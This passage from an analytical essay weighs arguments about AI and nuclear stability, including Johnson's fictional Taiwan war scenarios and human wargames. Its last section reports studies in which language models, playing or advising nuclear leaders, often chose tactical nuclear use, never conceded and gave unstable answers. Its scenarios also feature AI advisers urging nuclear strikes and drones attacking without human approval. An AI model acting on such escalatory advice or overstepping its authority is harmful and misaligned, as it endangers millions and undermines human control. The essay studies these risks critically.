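Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon let an attacker destroy mobile missile launchers. Like Geist and Lohn, he points out that launchers can move before a weapon arrives, and an attacker would also have to track many of them at once across a large country.

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher just as it drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, and the attacker's missile arrives 30 minutes later. The launcher could be up to 20 kilometres away in any direction, which gives a search area of π × 20², or about 1,250 square kilometres. If the missile takes only ten minutes, the area falls to about 140 square kilometres, because it shrinks with the square of the time. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. AI can save time by finding the launcher in the images sooner, but it does not shorten the missile's flight time.

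The calculation assumes that the attacker loses sight of the launcher. If drones or satellites could follow it continuously and send new coordinates to the missile in flight, the size of the circle would hardly matter. Defense.info's *The Relationship between Nuclear Weapons and the New War Machines* claims that networks of sensors, AI and conventional missiles can already destroy almost any target, including mobile nuclear missiles. That is a much stronger claim than saying such a network can hit one moving vehicle. A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all the launchers at about the same time, and missing a few could lead to nuclear retaliation.

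Submarines are even harder to find. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but their small size limits their power, and communicating underwater is difficult, which makes it hard to report a submarine's position in real time. British and Chinese submarines pass through known chokepoints, which makes them easier to look for. Even there, Horowitz thinks an attacker would need a vast number of sensors and much better batteries and electronics, as well as better AI.

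He concedes that faster progress in AI and these related technologies would make such attacks a greater risk, and progress in AI has been much faster than the forecasts he cites. In a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the average AI researcher expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research by itself in about 45 years, with individual answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that in October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption in computer science. These results came several years earlier than even the most optimistic answers in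 the survey.

This weakens any reassurance based on slow progress in AI, but mathematics is unusually well suited to computers because a program can search for a proof without physical equipment such as seabed sensors. Horowitz's objections about batteries, underwater communication and the speed of weapons still stand, although AI may help engineers with those problems too. The defender can also use better AI, as Geist argued.

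Faster progress might even reduce a different danger, that of accidents. Horowitz reasons that very capable algorithms would have fewer accidents and that armed forces would not deploy very poor ones. He worries most about systems that are impressive enough to deploy but not yet reliable. The 2026 results therefore make hidden forces seem less secure in the long run, but they do not show that AI in early warning will be less safe.

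### Is the technology to blame, or politics?

Kroenig thinks the debate focuses too much on weapons and too little on the governments that own them. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he complains that scholars write about generic nuclear states and seldom name particular ones. He points out that bakers and arsonists both use fire, but for different purposes. He expects the United States and its allies to use new technology to defend an international order that suits them, and Russia and China to use it to change that order.

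Kroenig also calls "use it or lose it" pressure a false dilemma, because a threatened government has many options, of which starting a nuclear war is the worst. He is equally sceptical that an even balance of power keeps the peace. In the bargaining model of war, which many scholars now prefer, two evenly matched states are more likely to disagree about who would win, which makes it harder to settle their dispute without fighting. On this view, clear American superiority could be safer than parity.

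His evidence from the Cold War is that Moscow started 13 of its 17 crises with nuclear-armed opponents. This suggests that political ambition matters a great deal, though judging who started a crisis depends partly on which event one counts as its beginning. The figure also provides little evidence about what happens after a crisis starts, the stage that concerns Johnson most.

The false-dilemma argument works well against the idea that a calm leader would choose nuclear war just because some missiles were vulnerable. It is less convincing when the leader believes an attack has begun, a possibility Kroenig himself mentions when he summarises the literature. Johnson fears that Beijing would wrongly believe this in a conventional war with the United States, and good intentions in Washington would not help much if Beijing could not see them.

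Kroenig thinks the danger from new technology is wider than other scholars recognise, because any technology that seems to give Russia or China a local advantage could tempt it to attack a neighbour, which could draw in the United States and lead to nuclear escalation. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), a study of emerging technologies in the war in Ukraine, argues that they gave Russia an exaggerated belief in its own superiority. That fits both Kroenig's account of aggression and Johnson's warning that false beliefs about technology can be dangerous. But Kroenig's division between powers that defend the existing order and powers that challenge it is less useful for India and Pakistan. In May 2025 a conflict between them quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026)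 recounts.

Johnson's position is closer to Kroenig's than the dispute suggests. In a 2020 article that Zatsepina (2026) cites in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, he argued that AI's effect on deterrence depends less on what it can do than on what other states think it is for. *Products of patrons and producers* criticises scholars who treat a technology's strategic effects as fixed in advance. That criticism would be unfair to Johnson's theory, but it applies more to the passages where he writes, without saying whose AI or which crisis he means, that AI will leave less time for decisions or add new rungs to the escalation ladder.

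Luba Zatsepina, of Liverpool John Moores University, supplies some of that missing detail. She discusses Johnson's work directly and mostly builds on it. In Western thinking, deterrence usually means threatening a response so that an opponent does not act. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to restraining or holding back, and it includes taking the initiative before the opponent moves. Under its 2024 policy document, Russia also aims to keep an enemy uncertain about when and where Russia would retaliate, whereas Western governments tend to prefer clear signals.

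Suppose Russia moves missiles early in a crisis to deter NATO. An American decision-support system trained on Western assumptions might classify the move as preparation for an attack, and American forces might raise their alert level in response. Russian software could then misread the American reaction. Both errors could happen without a malfunction if each system interpreted the other side's behaviour using its own side's idea of deterrence.

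Zatsepina shows that the difference in doctrine is real, but she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. She points out that human analysts already make this mistake, so it is uncertain how much software would add. A programmer who knew about *sderzhivanie* could make a system consider both interpretations, but one who did not could build the error in, and automation bias might stop officers from noticing it. Politics and technology are hard to separate here, so Kroenig's insistence on choosing between them is less useful than his demand for specific names.

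The choice matters for policy because, if the technology itself is the problem, governments should restrain everyone's use of it. Kroenig instead wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead and to keep advanced military technology away from Russia and China. Johnson's theory implies that this policy could make Beijing more afraid of a disarming strike. Kroenig would answer that restraint could invite a regional war that leads to such a strike. Neither has shown which danger is greater.

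### How much can anyone know?

Horowitz's most basic objection is that there is too little evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. This applies to his own optimism as much as to Johnson's pessimism, and he says one can make logical arguments on both sides. Johnson has also written that discussing such technologies necessarily involves some speculation. The introduction to the roundtable in which Horowitz's article appeared, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes a more pessimistic view than his, arguing that new technologies are already undermining the assumptions of rationality on which deterrence depends.

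Lin thinks the literature is lopsided. In February 2025 he used the Perplexity chatbot to search for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022, and found several hundred items. He excluded articles on arms control and those reflecting the American military's views, and the rest were mostly negative. A chatbot search is a rough way to survey a field, and excluding the military's views probably removed some optimists. Lin thinks the worries have some basis but cover only a small part of the subject.

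Lin's solution is to judge particular uses of AI. A use is less risky if mistakes have small consequences, companies have experience with something similar, and people have time to review the output. It is also less risky if people can check the answer against known facts, the rest of the system works without the AI, and the damage from a failure can be limited. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these criteria, but guessing during a crisis whether an enemy intends to attack meets almost none. The criteria support Johnson's concern about AI advice in a crisis, and one can accept that concern without sharing Johnson's view of AI in general. They do not, however, give a probability of war.

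In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay rejects both hype and fear. He gives a language model material on military doctrine, past crises and wargames, then prompts it to weigh escalation against restraint. He repeats this hundreds of times under different conditions. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider conflict between the United States, China and Russia in 2035.

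In these simulations, leaders tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional war in one region, well before their country's survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and the most common endings are a stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage. Keay reached similar conclusions about first use from exercises with human players, but he had also given the model lessons from human exercises and wargames, which makes the agreement less impressive. He presents the results as a way to explore possible wars and does not claim they predict what real leaders would do.

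Other simulations have produced more frightening results. Keay mentions research at King's College London in which language models tended to use nuclear weapons against each other, though he considers its scenarios too abstract to be very informative about real crises. Zatsepina cites experiments by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents often escalated and sometimes launched nuclear weapons. If the results depend this much on how researchers set up the exercise, neither set is a good guide to the likelihood of nuclear war.

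Keay wants leaders to use such simulations because they reveal possibilities that a few historical cases cannot. Johnson fears that if leaders see many plausible simulations of nuclear use, it will seem normal to them. Researchers could partly test that fear by giving officials different simulations and measuring whether their willingness to use nuclear weapons changes. The experiment would not reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, but it would be a better guide than intuition to how leaders respond.

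The absence of a nuclear war is even weaker evidence about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one was 0.5 per cent a year and AI doubled it to 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next ten years would fall from about 95 per cent to about 90 per cent. A decade without one would be likely in either case, so it would be little evidence of whether AI had doubled the risk. Critics therefore cannot treat the lack of a disaster as proof that Johnson exaggerates, though the lack of evidence does not support him either.

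The size of the possible disaster is a good reason to take modest precautions before the evidence arrives, such as testing systems against false data or making sure that officers have information from outside the software. It is a weaker reason for precautions that carry risks of their own. A ban on AI in early warning might prevent a false alarm caused by software, but it might also deprive an officer of a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. Kroenig could also invoke precaution to argue that America should keep its technological lead.

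Some precautions avoid this problem because they work whether or not AI makes false alarms more common. Lin gives the example of missiles in fixed silos, which a government may feel it has to launch as soon as it gets a warning. Without them, leaders would feel less pressure to fire at once on a mistaken warning, whether it came from an algorithm, an old satellite or a training tape. Lin does not say whether the United States should give up these missiles.

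## What Johnson's fictional war scenarios can and cannot show

Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which both sides relied on AI. In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) therefore imagines two wars over Taiwan in 2030. He uses them to challenge the belief that two states able to destroy each other can fight a small war without much risk of a nuclear one.

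### Two readings of a nuclear stalemate

The stability–instability paradox is the idea that a nuclear stalemate deters all-out war but makes smaller conflicts more likely. When both sides have second-strike capability, each expects the other to avoid all-out war, so each feels freer to use force at a lower level. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart made the point in 1954, and the American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it in a 1961 essay.

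Scholars disagree about how safe that freedom is, and Johnson takes two readings of the paradox from Christopher Watterson. In the red-line model, both sides fear nuclear war enough to stop short of it, so a small conflict has a negligible chance of turning nuclear. In the brinkmanship model, small conflicts always carry some nuclear risk, and states exploit it. A government that cannot make a nuclear threat believable can still prolong a confrontation that neither side fully controls and wait for the other to give way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

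Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and doubts that better technology would remove the danger. He borrows an analogy from the deterrence theorist Robert Jervis about the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to be just as frightening. Johnson expects states with AI in their NC3 to take greater risks in the same way. The analogy only works for leaders who want to frighten someone, because a government that only wanted to avoid a collision would be safer with better brakes.

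### The flash war

The first scenario rests on four assumptions. Great-power rivalry has intensified in the Indo-Pacific, particularly around Taiwan. The United States and China are in an intense security dilemma. China has expanded its nuclear forces, and Washington accepts that the two countries are vulnerable to each other. Both have put AI for strategic decision-making into their nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

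In the story, the United States and China both rush their systems into use. The United States fields a prototype called the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS) before it has finished testing it. China, afraid of losing its advantage, introduces the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). The crisis begins the day after a group of American officials visits Taipei.

| Time | What happens |
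|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese surveillance vessel and sinks it. |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations push the incident past Beijing's threshold for action. |
| 07:15 | Hackers target American and Taiwanese military networks, and China's mobile nuclear launchers make suspicious movements. |
| 07:20 | SPRS reports a major threat and recommends a show of force. |
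| 07:25 | The White House authorises an autonomous bomber to fly over the strait. |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports more communication between American commanders in the Pacific and the Pentagon. |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises the threat level for a pre-emptive American strike. |
| 07:45 | SIAS advises a limited conventional strike on important American forces, such as those on Guam. |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders authorise the strike. |
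| 07:55 | SPRS warns Washington of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear response. |

The advice to use nuclear weapons comes only 85 minutes after the collision. A limited nuclear exchange follows and kills millions of people before the two sides agree to stop.

People authorise every major step in the story. The White House sends the bomber, Chinese military leaders order the conventional strike, and leaders in both capitals approve the nuclear exchange. Investigators are reassured to learn that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. A rule requiring human control would not have prevented this war, because both sides would have complied with it.

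The story's weak point is how quickly people agree to the advice. The first two approvals each come five minutes after it is given. Petrov had only minutes because, if the warning had been real, missiles would already have been on their way. At 07:25 in the story, the only attack under way on the United States is in cyberspace, and nothing forces the White House to answer so soon. A bomber from Guam would need more than three hours to reach the strait, so unless it was already in the air nearby, the nuclear war would start before it arrived. Johnson concedes in a footnote that commanders might buy time to think and so avert the war, which is a large concession because the outcome depends on their failure to do so.

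He also leaves out how SPRS came to advise on nuclear weapons. Its designers meant it for tasks such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management. This change matters more than most events in the timetable because it takes the government from a fairly uncontroversial use of AI to the one Johnson fears.

### Operation Island Freedom

In the second scenario, an ailing Xi Jinping invades Taiwan to secure his legacy. Chinese drones learn that an American carrier group is nearby. They are low on power and out of contact with their commanders, so they attack without human approval and cripple the carrier. The Pentagon responds by sending a B-21 bomber, escorted by AI-controlled drones, to strike the naval base on Hainan Island that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines.

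The United States intends this as a limited conventional strike, but China sees it as an attack on its second-strike capability. China responds with conventional strikes on American forces in Japan and Guam. It also detonates a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii to disable electronics and deter further attacks.

Unlike in the flash war, machines make a lethal decision here. But people make the more dangerous decision, to bomb the submarine base. A bomber without any AI would probably have alarmed Beijing just as much, so AI better explains how the two navies started fighting than why the war turned nuclear. The second half of the scenario is the kind of inadvertent escalation Posen described.

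Johnson offers the two scenarios as illustrations of inadvertent and accidental nuclear use, but in both, leaders use nuclear weapons on purpose. They do not intend the series of misunderstandings that makes nuclear use seem necessary.

### How the stories changed

*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson 2022) sets the flash war in 2025. The 2024 article moves it to 2030 but keeps almost exactly the same timetable. In both articles, the collision that leads to the nuclear exchange happens on 14 June and leaders authorise the exchange on 12 December, so the flash war lasts six months if the dates are taken literally. *AI and the Bomb* opens with a version set in June 2025, which lasts less than two hours, according to Arms Control Today.

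That is plainly an editing mistake. Moving the war from 2025 to 2030 is more revealing, because the timetable stays the same despite five more years of AI development. This suggests that Johnson did not base the timings on what the technology could do at either date. He was not making a forecast, so it does not count against him that the war did not happen in June 2025. But no event could count against the scenario, because he can always postpone the war.

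In the 2025 policy note, Johnson extends the crisis to as long as 48 hours, about 34 times the length of the original countdown. Chinese software interprets the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends countermeasures. Taiwanese software then treats the countermeasures as aggression and triggers the automatic deployment of coastal missile batteries, while officials struggle to regain control. This version never mentions American involvement, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so it is unclear who fights the nuclear exchange with China. The stability–instability paradox concerns two nuclear-armed states, so it does not apply to this version of the crisis.

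In the article's version of Operation Island Freedom, Chinese drones attack first, but the policy note also changes this scenario, so that the AI on an American ship mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an imminent attack and fires first. China's software then recommends a nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand what is happening.

These differences matter for Johnson's claim about what causes the war and for his remedy. If AI leads to war by leaving leaders almost no time, having two days should help a great deal, because presidents could telephone each other and analysts could investigate the collision. If the war happens anyway, the more important causes must be automatic responses and software that mistakes routine movements for hostile ones. The multiple human confirmations Johnson recommends might stop a war driven by automatic deployments,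 but they would do much less in the 85-minute version, where people already confirm the major decisions.

### Johnson's case for fiction

Johnson uses fictional scenarios because other methods have little evidence to draw on. Statistical models of conflict are based on past wars, mostly civil wars, and cannot account for developments without precedent. Research on the stability-instability paradox relies heavily on two rivalries, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. A scenario can combine historical evidence with imagination and lead policymakers to question their assumptions.

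Johnson's approach draws on "fictional intelligence", or FICINT, a term the writers August Cole and P. W. Singer coined for storytelling based on real research. NATO and the British Ministry of Defence have both used the method. Johnson wants scenarios to be empirically plausible, meaning the technology exists or is in development. He also wants them to be theoretically rigorous, so that the author does not simply reason backwards from a chosen ending. Readers should be able to ask which assumptions might fail and how events could have gone differently.

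Johnson acknowledges that fiction about future war relies on hypotheses nobody can falsify and rarely considers what either side is trying to achieve once the fighting starts. He also warns that groupthink may lead writers to repeat what their own country's security experts already believe, and that writers tend to treat AI and cyber weapons as magic.

Some of these points come from *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), in which Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, reviews three novels about a war between the United States and China, including *Ghost Fleet* by Cole and Singer. Jacobsen thinks such books stretch the imagination, but he finds no sensible strategic logic for the war in any of the three, and each needs a contrived event to end it. He warns that fiction "smuggles in assumptions and theories" that deserve as much scrutiny as those in nonfiction. This matters in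 practice because military commanders asked their subordinates to read *Ghost Fleet*, and Johnson notes that American think tanks used it to argue for a faster "pivot" to Asia.

Johnson's scenarios address the risk of nuclear escalation, which *Ghost Fleet* almost ignores, but they have the same trouble with endings. Johnson ends the flash war in a single sentence after millions of deaths, and breaks off Operation Island Freedom soon after the nuclear explosion. Jacobsen suggests reading another of the novels, *2034*, as a parable about hubris and miscalculation. The flash war scenario also works better as a parable than as a realistic account of how a war would unfold.

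### Can a story support a theory?

Johnson writes that his scenarios "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions of the red-line model. In his conclusion, however, he goes too far when he finds support for the brinkmanship model and says that the scenarios expand the evidence on the paradox.

An observation supports one theory over another if it is more likely to occur when the first theory is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, puts it this way:

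new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under theory A ÷ its probability under theory B)

Suppose a reader thinks the two models are equally likely, and then a real crisis over Taiwan turns nuclear. If that outcome was five times as likely under the brinkmanship model as under the other, the odds in favour of the brinkmanship model rise from 1:1 to 5:1. A fictional nuclear war leaves the odds at 1:1, because Johnson could write the same ending whichever model was true. The story might still change the reader's mind by describing an overlooked route to war, but evidence that the route is realistic has to come from elsewhere.

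The scenario's assumptions also limit what it can show. Johnson hypothesizes that putting AI into nuclear systems makes unintended nuclear use more likely. His scenario assumes that both countries have done so, and the plot adds that they rushed, although it is disputed whether real governments would. To show that AI raised the risk, he would need to compare this crisis with a similar one in which leaders had no such systems, but he does not write one.

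The plots also do not fit the brinkmanship model well, in which states deliberately run risks to win concessions. The American show of force and the explosion off Hawaii resemble brinkmanship. But the flash war starts with a collision that the scenario does not describe as planned, and China strikes because it fears a disarming attack. In Operation Island Freedom, Xi invades for his legacy. That scenario's listed assumptions also do not include mutual vulnerability, the condition that is supposed to produce the paradox.

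Detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. After the collision, the flash war requires three pieces of forceful advice and three decisions to follow that advice. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). These numbers are illustrative, and there could be many other routes to nuclear war, so a low probability for this one would not refute Johnson.

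The flash war scenario is more useful against sweeping claims, such as the idea that human approval is enough to keep AI from contributing to a nuclear war. Anyone who believes this has to explain which step in the scenario could not happen.

### Wargames with human players

In a wargame, the designer writes the opening and the players decide what happens next. Johnson cites *Dangerous Straits* (2022), which describes a game set in 2027 that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) ran with the NBC programme *Meet the Press*. One team, which included two members of Congress, played American defence officials. Another played China's Central Military Commission, and a third group ran the game and judged the results, as CNAS (2022) announced at the time.

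In the CNAS war game, both sides crossed red lines. CNAS concluded that China might threaten to use nuclear weapons or stage a limited nuclear demonstration, despite its promise not to use them first. This makes the explosion off Hawaii less far-fetched. The game supports the flash war much less, although Johnson cites it in that context in the policy note. CNAS expected a long conflict in which neither side would have the upper hand after the first week. It traced the danger of misread signals to differences in the two countries' military strengths and weaknesses, which would exist without AI.

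A single game cannot show how much the outcome depends on the players. Cancian and Heginbotham ran the game in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* 15 times. The players came from the American national security community, and members of the intelligence agencies played China. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian 2025) reports that seven China teams used nuclear weapons. Some China teams opened with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, much like the one Johnson imagined. Other games ended in a ceasefire without nuclear use, and three ended in a nuclear holocaust.

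The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing. By weeks three to five, its forces on Taiwan were short of supplies, and the China teams had to choose between a bad settlement, likely defeat and nuclear weapons. These games give some support to the idea that a conventional war over Taiwan could turn nuclear, but they suggest that the prospect of defeat may matter more than the speed of machines. Cancian warns against treating the frequency of nuclear use in the games as its probability in a real war. The players acted as military commanders, and political leaders might have restrained them.

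*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, an article in *International Security*, provides some evidence for such restraint. It examines declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials took part. The participants decided against launching nuclear attacks, partly to avoid retaliation and partly because they worried about their reputations.

### Crisis simulations with language models

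Games like these show how people might behave, but not what an AI adviser might tell them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London observes that Johnson and others had to theorise about this without data on how AI makes such decisions. Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action from a 30-step version of Kahn's escalation ladder. The action did not have to match the stated intention.

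Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 and 86 per cent of its games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and twice a random accident built into the game turned a lesser move by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline marked the point at which a losing side would lose for good and did not give the model less time to think, so the result does not clearly support Johnson's fear of time pressure. It is closer to the failing invasion in Cancian and Heginbotham's games than to the five-minute decisions of the flash war. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot.

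*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising, put each version to every model five times, shuffled the order of the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

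Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. When Jensen and colleagues also counted nuclear threats, the figure ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. Payne's results differ partly because his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent, of games that long. The rest of the gap may come from opponents who escalate in return, and from differences in the scenarios and models.

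The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This supports Johnson's warning that such software is unreliable, but it also suggests that his flash war is too orderly. If asked the same question again at 07:21, SPRS might have advised patience, and officials who saw both answers might not have trusted either. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Two rival systems might therefore behave less alike than SPRS and SIAS do.

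None of these figures measures what a real government would do. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English and could not ask for more information, consult an ally or negotiate. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is impossible to tell whether the models are more or less willing than officials to threaten nuclear use. A military system with its own data and instructions might also give different advice. Above all, the benchmark does not test whether a leader would accept the model's recommendation within five minutes, which the flash war depends on.
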